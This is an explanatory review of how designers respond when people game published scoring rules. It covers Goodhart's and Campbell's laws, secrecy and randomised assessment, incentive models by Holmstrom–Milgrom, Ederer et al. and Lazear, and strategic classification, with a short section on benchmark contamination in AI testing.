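# How designers respond when people game published evaluation and allocation criteria

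## Why published criteria are gamed, and the responses available

Gaming means raising one's score in ways that do not serve the score's purpose, whether or not this breaks a rule. *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) gives a classroom example. A teacher notices that students who ask questions learn more, and announces that part of the grade will depend on how many questions each student asks. Students then ask questions even when they have nothing to ask. Some of these questions disrupt the lesson, and the teacher can no longer tell from the count who is learning.

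Before the teacher's announcement, questions came mostly from students who were following the lesson, so the number of questions was a fair proxy, or measurable stand-in, for learning. The announcement gave everybody a second reason to ask. The same can happen with any scoring rule, meaning any formula, test or list of criteria that turns observations about someone into a score, a rank or a decision. A designer sets the rule and makes it known, and participants (people, organisations, AI developers) want something that depends on the result.

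### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The best-known statement of the problem comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each country tended to pick whichever measure of money had so far moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. The British economist Charles Goodhart remarked on this in a paper for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. A Reserve Bank of Australia bibliography lists the paper as the first reference to Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Goodhart later described the remark, in *Goodhart's law* (2018), as a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation and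 no deeper analysis. The version most people know, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's, from 1997.

Donald Campbell, an American social scientist, came to his law through evaluating social programmes. He presented a version of *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) at a conference in Hungary in May 1974, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, note that he arguably has precedence over Goodhart. Campbell proposed two "pessimistic laws": the more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". He called his evidence mostly anecdotal. In Chicago, for example, vote counting had elaborate safeguards and the census had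 very few, yet people trusted the census more. He explained that jobs, money and power had always depended on the votes, while until recently nobody had used the census for political decisions.

The two laws overlap but differ. Goodhart's law concerns a controller who finds that a relationship between two quantities has stopped holding, which can happen without anyone being dishonest. Campbell's law concerns people under pressure, who corrupt an indicator more as it is used more, and harm the activity itself as well. In the classroom, Goodhart's law describes the question count that no longer predicts learning, and Campbell's law also covers the harm to the lesson. Goodhart later added that authorities often want to show they have met the targets they set, and may let manipulation pass for that reason. This complicates the search for remedies, because the designer may not want to stop the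 gaming.

A proxy can also fail when no one games it. Manheim points out that height goes with skill at basketball, but among very tall people the best players are unlikely to be the tallest. Selecting for extreme values of an imperfect measure weakens its link with the goal even when participants do nothing, so hiding the rule would not help in such cases.

### What participants can do about a score

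Participants who know the rule can respond by improving what the designer set out to measure. Designers publish criteria because they hope for this response.

They can also shift effort towards the part that is measured. Campbell cites an employment office that rated its staff by the number of cases they handled, and got quick, ineffective interviews. When the office rated them by the number of people placed in work, they concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected those who most needed help. Staff can do this without reporting any false figures. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, describe subtler moves of this kind by American law schools. Some cut their full-time intake to raise the median test score of their students, and created make-work jobs for their own graduates to raise the employment figure.

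People can also falsify the record. Where superiors judged American police departments by the share of crimes solved, some officers failed to record complaints, or recorded them only after solving the case. There was no independent record of complaints to check against. Burglars who confessed to many old burglaries could get lighter sentences, because each confession raised the department's rate. The sociologist whose fieldwork Campbell relied on believed that some of these confessions were false.

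Outsiders cannot tell from a rising score which kind of gaming produced it, but the remedies differ. Uncertainty about the criteria can make it risky to concentrate on only a few of them, but it does little to stop a clerk who will alter whatever figure turns out to matter. Detecting false figures requires someone with independent access to the facts. In Texarkana in the United States, an outside evaluator discovered that private contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test gains had taught the answers to questions that would appear in the final test. The contractors argued that a higher score on that test was the agreed goal.

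### Keeping participants uncertain

Several of the responses Manheim describes work by leaving participants unsure of what will count. The simplest is secrecy. People who do not know the formula, the weights or the questions cannot aim at them, so their best course is to pursue the goal itself. This works only if they understand the goal, since students who do not know even the subject of a test have no reason to study. Secrecy also becomes less effective over time, because participants work out the rule from who gets rewarded, and officials who know it may have their own reasons to disclose it. People also have little reason to trust a rule they cannot see, and in some fields the law requires disclosure.

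A designer who uses randomisation can publish the possible criteria but draw the weights, questions or inspection dates by lot. Effort aimed at one criterion is then rewarded only some of the time. But randomly drawn weights do not reflect how important each criterion is, and participants may resent unequal rewards for equal work. Ederer and colleagues add that randomisation exposes workers to risk, for which an employer has to compensate them with higher pay. In their formal model, they weigh this cost against the gain from more balanced effort.

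Manheim describes rotation, the replacement of criteria or questions at intervals, as a way to maintain secrecy. Examiners write new tests each year because last year's are no longer secret. What a participant learned about the old questions loses most of its value. The designer has to produce new material every time, and cannot be sure that a mark of 70 means the same this year as it did last year.

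Post hoc specification goes further by having the designer choose the criteria or weights after participants have acted. The designer can then ignore a measure that people have plainly gamed, and the prospect of this discourages gaming beforehand. However, the designer could also choose criteria to suit a favourite or to justify a decision already made, and participants get feedback late. As a safeguard, Manheim suggests announcing all the measures at the start, leaving only the weights or exclusions for later, and having an uninvolved third party choose them.

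The idea behind these responses is old. In 1830 the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued, in a passage that Ederer and colleagues quote, that candidates for the civil service should not know which part of the field their examination would cover. Their uncertainty would make "aptitude of equal necessity in relation to every part". An examination has time for only a sample of the syllabus. Candidates who know the sample will learn it, and their marks will be poor evidence of how well they know the rest. When any topic might come up, a cautious candidate studies them all. This works only if the syllabus is public, so that candidates know what to learn, and if the candidates are cautious. Someone who enjoys a gamble can still learn half the topics and hope those come up.

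Bevan and Hood (2004), in *Targets, inspections, and transparency*, applied the argument to English hospitals. The National Health Service (NHS) had for three years given its organisations star ratings based on targets. In the first two years, managers knew the government's priorities but did not learn exactly how the ratings would reflect them until about a week before publication. For the third round, a new assessor, the Commission for Health Improvement, published the list of targets during the year to which they applied, and there were calls to publish full specifications before the year began. Bevan and Hood thought this was the wrong direction. They wanted to keep targets, because they believed the gains in measured performance were unlikely to be all gaming or bad data, but to add "more randomness in the assessment of performance, at the expense of transparency". Inspectors could arrive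 unannounced, managers might not know who would assess them, and the weights of targets could be unpredictable. They illustrated the problem with a story, which they admit may be apocryphal, about a Soviet factory that made only enormous nails because its target was in tonnes. A manager who did not know whether assessors would weigh the nails or count them would have had less reason to do this.

They also acknowledge drawbacks to the proposal. An announced inspection prompts an organisation to examine itself beforehand, and surprise visits lose that benefit. Managers who cannot predict what their assessors will look at may become fatalistic and treat the ratings as a lottery. The article relies on analogy and reasoning and reports no trial of random weights. Later before-and-after studies examined what English hospitals did under the targets. Gwyn Bevan knew the system from inside, however,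 having directed the Commission's office for information on healthcare performance until September 2003.

### Changing the measure or the reward

A designer can instead keep the rule public and change what goes into it, for example by adding measures. If reading and arithmetic each make up half of a school's score, then science, art and physical education don't count, and Manheim argues that even a crude measure of the missing subjects reduces the pressure to drop them. But more measures make a rule harder to understand, and each one has to be protected against gaming. They also add little if the same trick works on all of them, as when students cheat in tests of every subject. Campbell assumed that several imperfect indicators would do better than one, but noted that another scholar of performance measures had doubted this in 1956.

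People can notice what a count leaves out. Programmers who rate one another's work will not reward a colleague for fast and sloppy code. The designer may go further and replace the narrow measure with a broad goal, stated in general terms, and have someone judge overall whether it has been met. Courts similarly apply a vague standard, such as reasonable care, where a precise rule would invite evasion. Relying on judgement takes up the judges' time and invites a new kind of gaming, in which people flatter the judges or try to look busy. Manheim also expects backstabbing where one person's reward is another's loss.

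Weakening rewards reduces the motive for gaming without changing the measure. A firm might pay its salespeople a bonus for reaching a set figure but nothing extra for exceeding it, which gives them less reason to steal credit from colleagues or badger customers. People may then stop once they reach the figure, and those just short of it still have a reason to cheat. A limit can also become a target. When regulators capped airline crews' duty hours, airlines tried to bring their crews as close to the cap as possible.

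It is sometimes best to abandon measurement because the incentive does more harm than good, but this leaves part of the system unmanaged. In most cases, Manheim prefers to keep the measurement and drop the reward, for instance by using performance figures to find staff who could mentor others. This arrangement may not last. The Year 1 phonics check, a British reading test, began as a way to find children at risk of falling behind, but soon became a way to grade teachers and schools.

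The remaining response, a gaming-robust rule, is a published rule whose weights already allow for how participants will react to it. The classroom teacher would ask what students will do once they know that questions count, and would give the number of questions little or no weight, however well it had predicted learning in the past. Nobody has to keep a secret, and participants can see where they stand. But the designer has to know how easily each participant can raise each measure, and everyone can see a wrong guess. Manheim's closest equivalent is "pre-gaming", in which designers imagine how people would exploit a proposed metric and add conditions to stop them. He warns against adding too many conditions. A school that counts a teacher's classroom hours discourages lesson planning, and if it then requires fixed amounts of planning, it takes away the teacher's freedom to choose the most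 useful activity.

### The same problem in AI testing

Developers and buyers compare AI models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method. A public benchmark is a fully published scoring rule, since anyone can read the questions and often the answers. AI developers train models on very large amounts of data, much of it text from the web. Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in that data. A developer can cause it deliberately, but it also happens unintentionally, when people copy benchmark questions onto web pages that developers later collect. The model may then repeat an answer it has already encountered, much as the Texarkana pupils did, and its score overstates how well it would do on new questions.

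Evaluators usually defend against gaming with a held-out test set, whose questions they keep from the developers of the models being tested. The developers know the kind of task but not the questions, which is secrecy in Bentham's sense. Some evaluators also use rotation, replacing their questions at intervals.

### Comparing the responses

Five standards are useful for comparing the responses. Accuracy is how closely the score matches the quality it stands for. Real effort is how much work participants put into the purpose behind the score. Durability is how long a response keeps working once participants have had time to study it. Burden includes the designer's money and the participants' time and risk. Fairness to participants covers equal treatment for equal work and whether people can know and challenge the grounds on which they are judged. The standards conflict with each other. For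 example, a surprise test in an unannounced subject might rank students' existing knowledge very accurately but lead to no studying.

There are several kinds of evidence on how well the responses work. Theorists make assumptions about what participants know, how burdensome they find effort and how much they dislike risk, then derive which rule works best. Their models can prove that a response works under stated conditions, but can't show how often those conditions hold. In field experiments, researchers randomly assign rules to people or organisations, so differences in behaviour beyond what chance would produce are effects of the rules. These experiments are usually short, and participants may know this. Campbell discusses this objection to a New Jersey experiment that guaranteed about 600 poor families an income for exactly three years. Sensible people would keep their jobs because they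 knew the money would stop, according to the objection, so the result might not apply to a permanent policy.

Before-and-after studies examine a real rule change, with full stakes and often across a whole country, but other things change in the same years. They also need a second measure that no one has a reason to game, because both success and gaming would raise the targeted score. The records of a single rating system can cover decades and show how a secret leaked or how often the designer had to change the formula. But they rarely show what would have happened under another rule, and the designer who keeps them may have the strongest motive to report success.

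## Economic models of hidden and random rewards

Economists usually model incentives with two parties, such as an employer who sets the pay and a worker who decides how hard to work and at what. The employer cannot watch the work and sees only a measure of its results, which depends partly on luck. In older models, the worker had a single task. Tying pay to results made the worker try harder but also made their income less certain, so the employer looked for the best compromise. These models imply that bonuses and commissions should be more common than they are. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) argued in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* that so many jobs pay a fixed wage because most jobs involve several tasks, or one task with several aspects.

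### Tasks that compete for effort

A teacher can spend an hour on basic skills, which a standardised test measures fairly well, or on curiosity and creative thinking, which it hardly measures at all. If the school pays a bonus for test scores, the teacher has a reason to work harder, but may also spend less time on creative thinking because that time could go toward raising scores. The school has no measure of creative thinking on which to base a second bonus, so it can correct this only by making the first bonus smaller.

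Holmstrom and Milgrom work out how much smaller. Suppose the teacher gets a salary plus an amount α for each unit of measured performance. The best value of α is

α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the school of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. The C terms describe how quickly effort becomes more burdensome to the teacher, and C₁₂ is the extra burden that work on one task adds to work on the other. The teacher's dislike of risk is r, and σ² is the amount of luck in the test scores. The denominator reflects the old compromise, in which the bonus is smaller when the scores involve more luck or the teacher dislikes risk more. The numerator is new. It subtracts the value of the unmeasured teaching that each extra unit of test preparation displaces, and C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount displaced. If both kinds of teaching are worth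 1 and each unit of one displaces half a unit of the other, the numerator falls from 1 to ½, and so does the bonus if the test is perfectly accurate.

The formula gives a negative bonus if the displaced teaching is worth more than the test preparation. A school can't use a negative bonus if teachers can effortlessly let scores fall, so its best option is to pay no bonus, even with a perfect test. Where work on basic skills makes the other teaching easier, C₁₂ is negative and the school should pay a larger bonus than it otherwise would.

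Holmstrom and Milgrom's other main example is a home remodelling contract. Bonuses for finishing on time are common in commercial construction but rare in home remodelling, even though delays there are frequent and disruptive. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that commercial buyers can specify and check quality, while a homeowner has no measure of courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. In their model, an hour spent on speed is as tiring as an hour spent on these unmeasured qualities, and the job is worth nothing to the owner if they get no attention. Any bonus for speed, however small, then leads the contractor to put all their effort into speed. Under a fixed fee, the contractor has no reason to prefer either and will divide their effort as the owner asks. The fixed fee is the best contract even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. This result assumes that people will do some work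 without a bonus, and it would not hold for someone who does nothing unless paid by results.

An employer who wants strong incentives for some tasks can also split the work into separate jobs. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that it is best to group the easily measured tasks in one job with strong incentives and the others in a second job with weak ones. For example, one teacher could drill basic skills for a bonus while a colleague on a fixed salary taught everything else.

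### Two types of worker

Tossing a coin to decide which task earns more does not help with a task that nobody can measure, because the employer cannot reward that task at all. Ederer and colleagues model a case in which both tasks have a usable measure, but the employer does not know which task a given worker finds easier. Half the workers find task 1 easier and half find task 2 easier, and each worker knows his own type. A unit of effort on the harder task is λ times as burdensome as one on the easier task, so for a worker who finds task 1 easier, efforts e₁ and e₂ have a total cost of ½(e₁ + λe₂)².

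The employer wants both tasks done. In the model, the value of the work is (δ × the smaller effort + the larger effort) / (δ + 1). When δ is 1, only the total effort matters. As δ grows, the value approaches the smaller effort. The employer pays a linear wage, made up of a fixed sum plus a separate rate per unit of measured output on each task.

With equal rates, each worker does only the task he finds easier. An employer who knew which task that was could pay λ times as much for the harder one. The worker would then earn the same for the same trouble however he divided his effort. The model assumes that a worker who is indifferent in this way works equally on both tasks, as the employer prefers. An employer who does not know which task each worker finds easier might publish two contracts and let workers choose.

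When λ = 1.25, contract A pays 8 per unit on task 1 and 10 on task 2, and is meant for workers who find task 1 easier. Contract B reverses the rates and is meant for the others. But workers who find task 1 easier will choose contract B, which pays 10 for that task, and ignore task 2. The other type will choose contract A for the same reason. The employer could raise the fixed sum in contract A to win back its intended workers, but each contract is always worth more to the type it was not meant for, because it pays more for that type's easier task. So if each type took its own contract, whichever type was worse off would gain by switching.

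Ederer and colleagues prove from this that no published menu of linear contracts can get both types to work on both tasks. At best the employer gets balanced work from one type while overpaying the other to keep it from switching, and sometimes it is cheaper to let both specialise. A simple published contract can produce balanced work if workers have no preference between the tasks, but the employer's payoff drops discontinuously once λ is even slightly above 1.

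### Drawing the pay rule by coin toss

The alternative is a form of randomisation. The employer publishes two linear pay rules, and a fair coin toss determines which one applies. One rule pays a high rate for task 1 and a low rate for task 2, and the other reverses them. Workers know both rules and the odds, but learn which rule applies only after they have done the work.

Suppose a worker has 10 hours to divide between two tasks, and a hidden coin flip decides which task pays 9 per hour and which pays 1. If he gives each task 5 hours, he earns 45 + 5 = 50 whichever way the coin falls. If he gives one task all 10 hours, he earns either 90 or 10, which also averages 50. A common way to represent dislike of risk is to value pay at its square root, so that going from 10 to 50 matters more to him than going from 50 to 90. Splitting the hours is then worth 7.07 to him, while specialising is worth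 6.32 on average, so he splits them.

Now suppose he is 10% more productive at task 1, and earns 10% more for each hour on it.

| Worker and choice | Pay if task 1 has the high rate | Pay if task 2 has the high rate | Average pay | Average square root of pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good at both, 5 hours each | 50 | 50 | 50 | 7.07 |
| Equally good at both, 10 hours on task 1 | 90 | 10 | 50 | 6.32 |
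| 10% better at task 1, 5 hours each | 54.5 | 50.5 | 52.5 | 7.24 |
| 10% better at task 1, 10 hours on task 1 | 99 | 11 | 55 | 6.63 |

A risk-neutral worker cares only about average pay, so he specialises, which pays 55 on average, instead of splitting his time evenly, which pays 52.5. The coin toss therefore does not help the employer. A risk-averse worker with the same advantage does best by dividing his time almost evenly, with about 5.5 hours on task 1.

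In the full model, if the low rate is k times the high rate β, the gap between a worker's efforts on his easier and harder task is

gap = ln[(λ − k) / (1 − kλ)] / [rβ(1 − k)]

When the low rate is zero, the gap simplifies to ln λ / (rβ), so it is half as large for a worker who is twice as risk-averse. The employer can narrow the gap by making the two rules less alike. If they are too alike (k at or above 1/λ), each worker goes back to doing only his easier task.

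### When the coin toss is worth its cost

The employer has to pay workers extra for bearing risk. Ederer and colleagues show that for any coin-toss scheme, there is a published contract that gets the same total effort with less risk. The coin toss can therefore be worthwhile only if it leads workers to divide their effort better, which it fails to do under three conditions.

The published contract is better for the employer than the coin toss if workers have no relevant private information. An employer who knows which task a worker finds harder can pay more for it, and a worker who finds the tasks equally hard will balance them without a coin toss. The published contract is also better if workers dislike risk too little for the toss to make them do both tasks, or if balance isn't valuable enough (δ is no greater than λ). In the last case specialising is efficient, so the employer has no reason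 to prevent it.

They then prove that the toss does better than every published menu of linear contracts in three settings, provided that the employer values balance enough. In one, the workers' hidden preference is very slight, so a small difference between the two pay rules is enough to balance their efforts, and the toss adds almost no risk. In another, workers dislike risk very strongly and luck has very little effect on the measures. Workers then protect themselves by dividing their efforts almost equally, which makes the result of the toss matter little to them.

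In the third setting, luck hardly affects the measures, or affects both in the same way. Ordinarily it helps to reward both tasks at similar rates, because bad luck on one measure may offset good luck on the other. Without that advantage, the employer can make the two rules as different as he likes. In the extreme case, the best value of k is close to −1. The employer would then deduct pay for output on one task at almost the rate he pays for the other, which actual workplaces seem unlikely to accept.

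In each setting the employer does almost as well as if he knew every worker's type. The proofs cover extreme cases, but Ederer and colleagues also computed the best scheme for less extreme ones. With r = 4, σ² = 0.02 and unrelated luck on the two tasks, the toss was best where δ was high and λ not too large. When they doubled r, the dislike of risk, and halved σ², the toss was best over a wider range. A designer can learn from these calculations whether raising each factor favors the toss, but not how many real workplaces or schools fall within the range where it is best.

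The comparison also leaves out nonlinear published rules, which matters when choosing between randomisation and a gaming-robust rule. In the example of the 10 hours, a gamble between 90 and 10 is worth as much to the square-root worker as a certain 40. The employer could therefore publish a rule that pays 50 for an even split and 40 for specialising, with suitable amounts in between. The worker would have the same incentive to split his hours as before, and the employer would pay a specialist 40 instead of an average of 50. Ederer and colleagues accept that such a rule would beat their coin toss if employers could write contracts of any complexity. Their case for the coin toss therefore depends partly on its simplicity, since they exclude complex contracts as hard to describe and understand. They cite an experiment in which people facing complex pay schemes chose efforts further from the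 ones that would have paid them best.

Under post hoc specification in the same model, the employer looks at the results before choosing which of the two published rules to apply. An employer who wants to save money will give the high rate to whichever task the worker did less of. In the example, a worker who specialises is then certain to get 10, while one who splits the hours still gets 50, so even a worker who is indifferent to risk divides his time. In an earlier version of the article, Ederer and colleagues showed that post hoc specification gives the employer at least as high a payoff as the coin toss, because efforts are closer to equal and workers bear less risk.

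They also considered jobs with so many tasks that checking all of them would be expensive. The employer can draw a few at random and reward only those. Rewarding fewer tasks, much like making the two pay rules less alike, leads workers to spread their efforts more evenly but exposes them to more risk. Bentham's examiners similarly test only a sample of the syllabus.

### When to announce what will be checked

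The coin toss depends on participants disliking risk. Withholding advance notice can work even on people who are indifferent to risk, if the penalty is large enough. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, uses the deterrence of speeding as a guide to how schools should set tests. In both cases the authority can check only part of what it cares about, and must decide whether to announce which part it will check.

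Lazear (2004) sets out the reasoning in *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*, an earlier version of the article, using a road of Z miles and G police officers, each of whom can watch one mile. A driver gains V from each mile of speeding and pays a fine K if caught. If the police take random, secret positions, the expected fine on any mile is K × G/Z. Drivers speed everywhere if this is less than V and nowhere if it is more. If the police announce their positions and K is greater than V, drivers slow down on those G miles and speed on the rest.

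Suppose, as an example, that drivers on a 100-mile road gain 10 for each mile they speed and are fined 50 on any mile where an officer is posted. If 10 officers are posted secretly, one per mile, the expected fine is 5 per mile, so everyone speeds along the whole road. The police would do better to announce the officers' locations, which would stop speeding on those 10 miles. With 30 officers, the expected fine rises to 15, so secrecy stops speeding on the whole road, while an announcement would let drivers speed on the other 70 miles. The better policy changes at 20 officers, where the expected fine equals the gain from speeding. More generally, announcing is better when K × G/Z < V < K, where K is the fine, G the number of officers, Z the length of the road in miles and V the gain per mile from speeding.

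The police can also choose something in between, by naming a stretch of road longer than they can fully watch. Lazear cites the California Highway Patrol, which announced on the July 4 weekend of 2004 that it was targeting 250 miles of Interstate 80 for checks on drunk drivers. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) reaches the related conclusion that police who want to minimise crime may do best to concentrate on arbitrarily chosen places or times and publicise the fact.

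When the model is applied to a test, the miles of road become the items in a syllabus and the officers become the questions. V is the effort of learning one item, and K is what a pupil loses by missing a question, for instance through a lower chance of getting into a good college. If the teacher draws 10 questions at random from 100 items, the expected penalty for not learning an item is a tenth of K. That may be enough to make a pupil who learns easily learn everything. A pupil who finds learning hard may decide that no item is worth the effort. For him, a list of the 10 questions is better, since he will at least learn those.

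Real classes contain both kinds of pupil, and some items are harder than others. Lazear gives an example with 100 items, 10 questions and a penalty of 0.5, where the difficulty of learning an item varies between 0 and 1. When most items are hard to learn, pupils learn an average of 2.5 items if the teacher announces the questions and 0.25 if the teacher keeps them secret. When most items are easy, pupils learn 7.5 with an announcement and 9.75 without one. For distributions between these two, the teacher can sometimes do best by announcing a shorter syllabus and drawing the questions from it.

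Lazear thinks schools already follow this logic. Young children often get a list of the ten words in Friday's spelling test, while graduate students may know only the general subject of an examination. He applies the same logic to teachers, arguing that those who would teach well anyway need only light, unpredictable checks, but poorly motivated ones may respond only to a test whose content they know. In his view, teaching to the test can be an improvement if the alternative was very little teaching.

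This seems to conflict with Holmstrom and Milgrom, who would weaken the reward for test scores where the untested part of teaching matters. Lazear replies that critics of testing mostly worry about material that a test could include but doesn't. He cites Daniel Koretz, a Harvard researcher on testing, who describes a test that always asks about regular polygons and never about irregular ones. Irregular polygons are no harder to test, so drawing questions from both would solve the problem. Broadening the questions would not help with curiosity if no practical question can measure it, so Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would apply there.

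The best choice also depends on what the authority wants. With few tax auditors, announcing which deductions they will check makes people honest about those deductions, while secrecy leaves everyone cheating on everything. But secrecy raises more money, because the fines exceed the tax people would have paid by reporting the announced deductions honestly. An authority that cares about revenue may therefore prefer secrecy, even though it doesn't deter cheating.

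### What participants have to believe

All of these models describe people who choose between kinds of real effort and can neglect a task but not falsify the record of it. Ederer and colleagues also assume that workers can refuse the job, so the employer has to compensate them for the risk. Pupils and public hospitals usually can't refuse assessment. A designer who randomises it may not have to compensate them for the extra risk, and so may have too little reason to limit that risk.

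The models also assume that participants know the odds. If drivers on the 100-mile road believe that there are 15 officers when there are really 30, they estimate the expected fine at 7.5 and speed everywhere, so secrecy deters no speeding. Pupils likewise have to know roughly how many questions to expect. Other theorists have modelled participants who must infer a hidden rule from what they see, and field experiments with unpredictable inspections test how people respond in practice.

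Finally, participants have to trust the designer not to favour a particular task. Ederer and colleagues find that the outcome is the same if the employer picks the rule while the workers are working, without committing to any odds, because an employer who expects equal output on both tasks has no reason to favour either. In the 10-hour example, a square-root worker who is equally good at both tasks but gives task 1 a 60% chance of the high rate will spend about 7.4 hours on it. At 75%, he will spend all 10. The managers of English hospitals knew the government's priorities, if not the exact formula behind the early star ratings, so they are unlikely to have thought that every target had an equal chance of counting.

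## Mathematical models of scoring rules that people see or guess

Economists who study incentives mostly ask how to get people to do useful work. Computer scientists have worked on a narrower problem called strategic classification, in which a bank or college accepts or rejects applicants who can change what it sees. A classifier is a rule that assigns each person to a group based on features, which are recorded facts such as a test score or number of credit cards.

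*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that children whose parents own many books tend to do well at school. An admissions office could use the number of books to predict success, but books are cheap, and parents who learned of the rule could buy many without reading them.

### A game with two moves

Hardt and colleagues describe the problem as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury moves first and publishes a rule. Contestant sees the rule and may change their features, at a cost that both players know. Jury's payoff is the share of people it sorts correctly according to their original features, so every change counts as gaming in this model. Contestant gets 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, minus the cost of any changes. Acceptance is therefore worth 2 more than rejection, and people change their features only if the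 changes needed for acceptance cost less than 2.

Jury can work out how people will respond and allow for it in advance. Suppose a college wants applicants whose true score is at least 60. Acceptance is worth 10 to each applicant, and each extra point costs 1 in coaching, which doesn't improve their ability. If the college publishes a cut-off of 60, applicants with true scores between 50 and 60 gain by buying enough coaching to reach it, and the college admits them all by mistake.

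So the college publishes 70 instead. An applicant with a true score of 65 pays 5 for coaching to gain the missing points and gets in. An applicant with 55 would have to pay 15 for a place worth 10, and doesn't try. The college therefore admits everyone above 60 and no one below it. Its only mistake is to turn away qualified applicants with exactly 60, who don't buy coaching because it would cost as much as the place is worth. If scores are whole numbers, a cut-off of 69 avoids this mistake, because an applicant with 60 then pays 9 and one with 59 would have to pay 10.

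The college now sorts people as accurately as if nobody could buy points, but qualified applicants with true scores between 60 and 70 have to buy enough points to reach 70. Someone at 69 must buy 1 point, and someone just above 60 must buy almost 10. If gaming were impossible, they would have got in without buying any. Researchers call the average amount that qualified people must spend to get accepted the social burden. If true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the burden is 1.25 per qualified applicant, and all of it falls on the quarter of them whose true scores are below 70.

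Real designers have to learn the right rule from examples. Hardt and colleagues proved that an efficient algorithm can get close to the best possible rule when costs are "separable", which roughly means that each set of features has its own price and people pay the difference to move from one set to another, as with books. For general costs, they proved that even a good approximation is NP-hard to find, so an efficient method for every case is very unlikely to exist. They tested their algorithm on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using a rough estimate of the revenue spammers would lose by changing their messages. It did better than a standard classifier even when spammers gamed only a little and the estimated costs were wrong.

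### When some people can game more easily than others

The cut-off of 70 works because every applicant pays the same for each extra point. If some pay only 0.5 per point and others pay 2, the first group can reach 70 from any score above 50, but the second only from above 65. The college then admits some weak applicants who have cheap coaching and rejects some stronger ones who don't, and no other cut-off would perfectly separate weaker applicants from stronger ones.

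Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study what a designer should do in this situation. Suppose the college now uses test scores to set the size of scholarships. Each student has a natural score η, which they would get without gaming, and a gaming ability γ. The college sees only the actual score x and awards βx + β₀, where β is the weight on the score and β₀ is a constant. It wants the award to match η as closely as possible. Students respond to the weight, so that

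x = η + mβγ

where m measures how easily anyone can manipulate the score. A larger weight leads to more gaming, and differences in scores then reflect γ more and η less.

Designers usually choose β by fitting it to past data. In Frankel and Kartik's main example, m is 1, and η and γ have equal variance and are uncorrelated. Before anyone games, the best-fit weight is 1. Once the college uses that weight, half the variation in scores comes from gaming, and the best fit drops to 0.5. At a weight of 0.5, students game less, so the scores become more informative and the best fit rises to 0.8. If the college re-fitted the weight every year, it would go from 1 to 0.5, then 0.8, then 0.61, and eventually settle at 0.68, the weight that best fits the data it produces.

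That is still too high. If the college sets β₀ to cancel out the average amount of gaming, its average squared error in this example is (1 − β)² + β⁴. The first term is the error from giving real differences too little weight, and the second is the error from rewarding gaming.

| Weight on the score | Best-fit weight for the resulting data | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (college ignores the score) | 1 | 1.00 |
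| 1 (fitted before anyone games) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.68 (re-fitted until it settles) | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 0.59 (smallest error) | 0.74 | 0.29 |

In this example, a weight fitted to data from before the scholarships existed is no better than ignoring the score. Re-fitting, which settles at a weight of 0.68, removes most of the error, and lowering the weight to 0.59 removes a little more. At 0.68 the college makes the best use of the data it has. A slightly lower weight uses that data almost as well, and it also reduces gaming and improves the data. Frankel and Kartik prove that the best weight in their model is always below any positive weight at which re-fitting would settle.

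The college then has to keep the weight at 0.59, even though a new analysis of its data would support raising it to 0.74. If students expect the college to do so, they will game more, and the weight will end up at 0.68 again. A dominant search engine might be able to commit to a lower weight. Competing banks or colleges probably can't, because any that ignored useful information would lose out to rivals. Post hoc specification helped the employer in Ederer and colleagues' model, but it does harm here, because a college that chose the weight after seeing the scores would choose the one that fitted best.

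The advice also depends on what the designer values. Students who are good at preparing for a test may also do well in later courses, so a college might care about that skill (γ) as well as η. In the example, once γ makes up more than about 38% of what the college wants to match, the college should use a larger weight than the one re-fitting settles on. A designer who wants people to work harder also has a reason to raise the weight. Other researchers have tried a rule designed to withstand gaming in a field experiment in Kenya.

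### Guessing a hidden rule

Hardt and colleagues considered secrecy "not a robust solution", because outsiders can often infer a rule from past decisions. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) model this kind of inference in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*. Each applicant sees some other people's features and results, estimates the rule from them, and responds as if the estimate were correct. The designer keeps using the rule it would have published, which already accounts for gaming, and hopes that secrecy will do no harm.

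The "price of opacity" is the designer's error rate when people respond to their estimates of the scoring rule, minus the error rate when they respond to the actual rule. If it is positive, the designer makes more mistakes by keeping the rule secret than by publishing it.

If the college keeps its cut-off of 70 secret and everyone guesses 69, an applicant with a true score of 64 adds five points, reaches 69, and fails despite being qualified. Everyone else between 60 and 70 also fails, because those below 69 stop at 69 and those just above it think they are already safe. With scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, this one-point error makes the college wrongly reject 10% of all applicants, so the price of opacity is 10 percentage points. If everyone guesses 71, the price of opacity is only 1 percentage point, because only applicants between 60 and 61 give up, while the others add slightly more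 than they need.

Ghalme and colleagues use the term "enlargement set" for the people whose result changes under secrecy. This set can be much larger than the group on whom the true and guessed rules disagree, because people who game tend to gather at the boundary. They prove that secrecy can only turn acceptances into rejections. Some of the people it keeps out are unqualified, so the price of opacity can be negative. But secrecy can't correct more mistakes than the published rule makes, so if the enlargement set is more than twice as large as the group that rule gets wrong, most of the changes must be new mistakes and the price must be positive.

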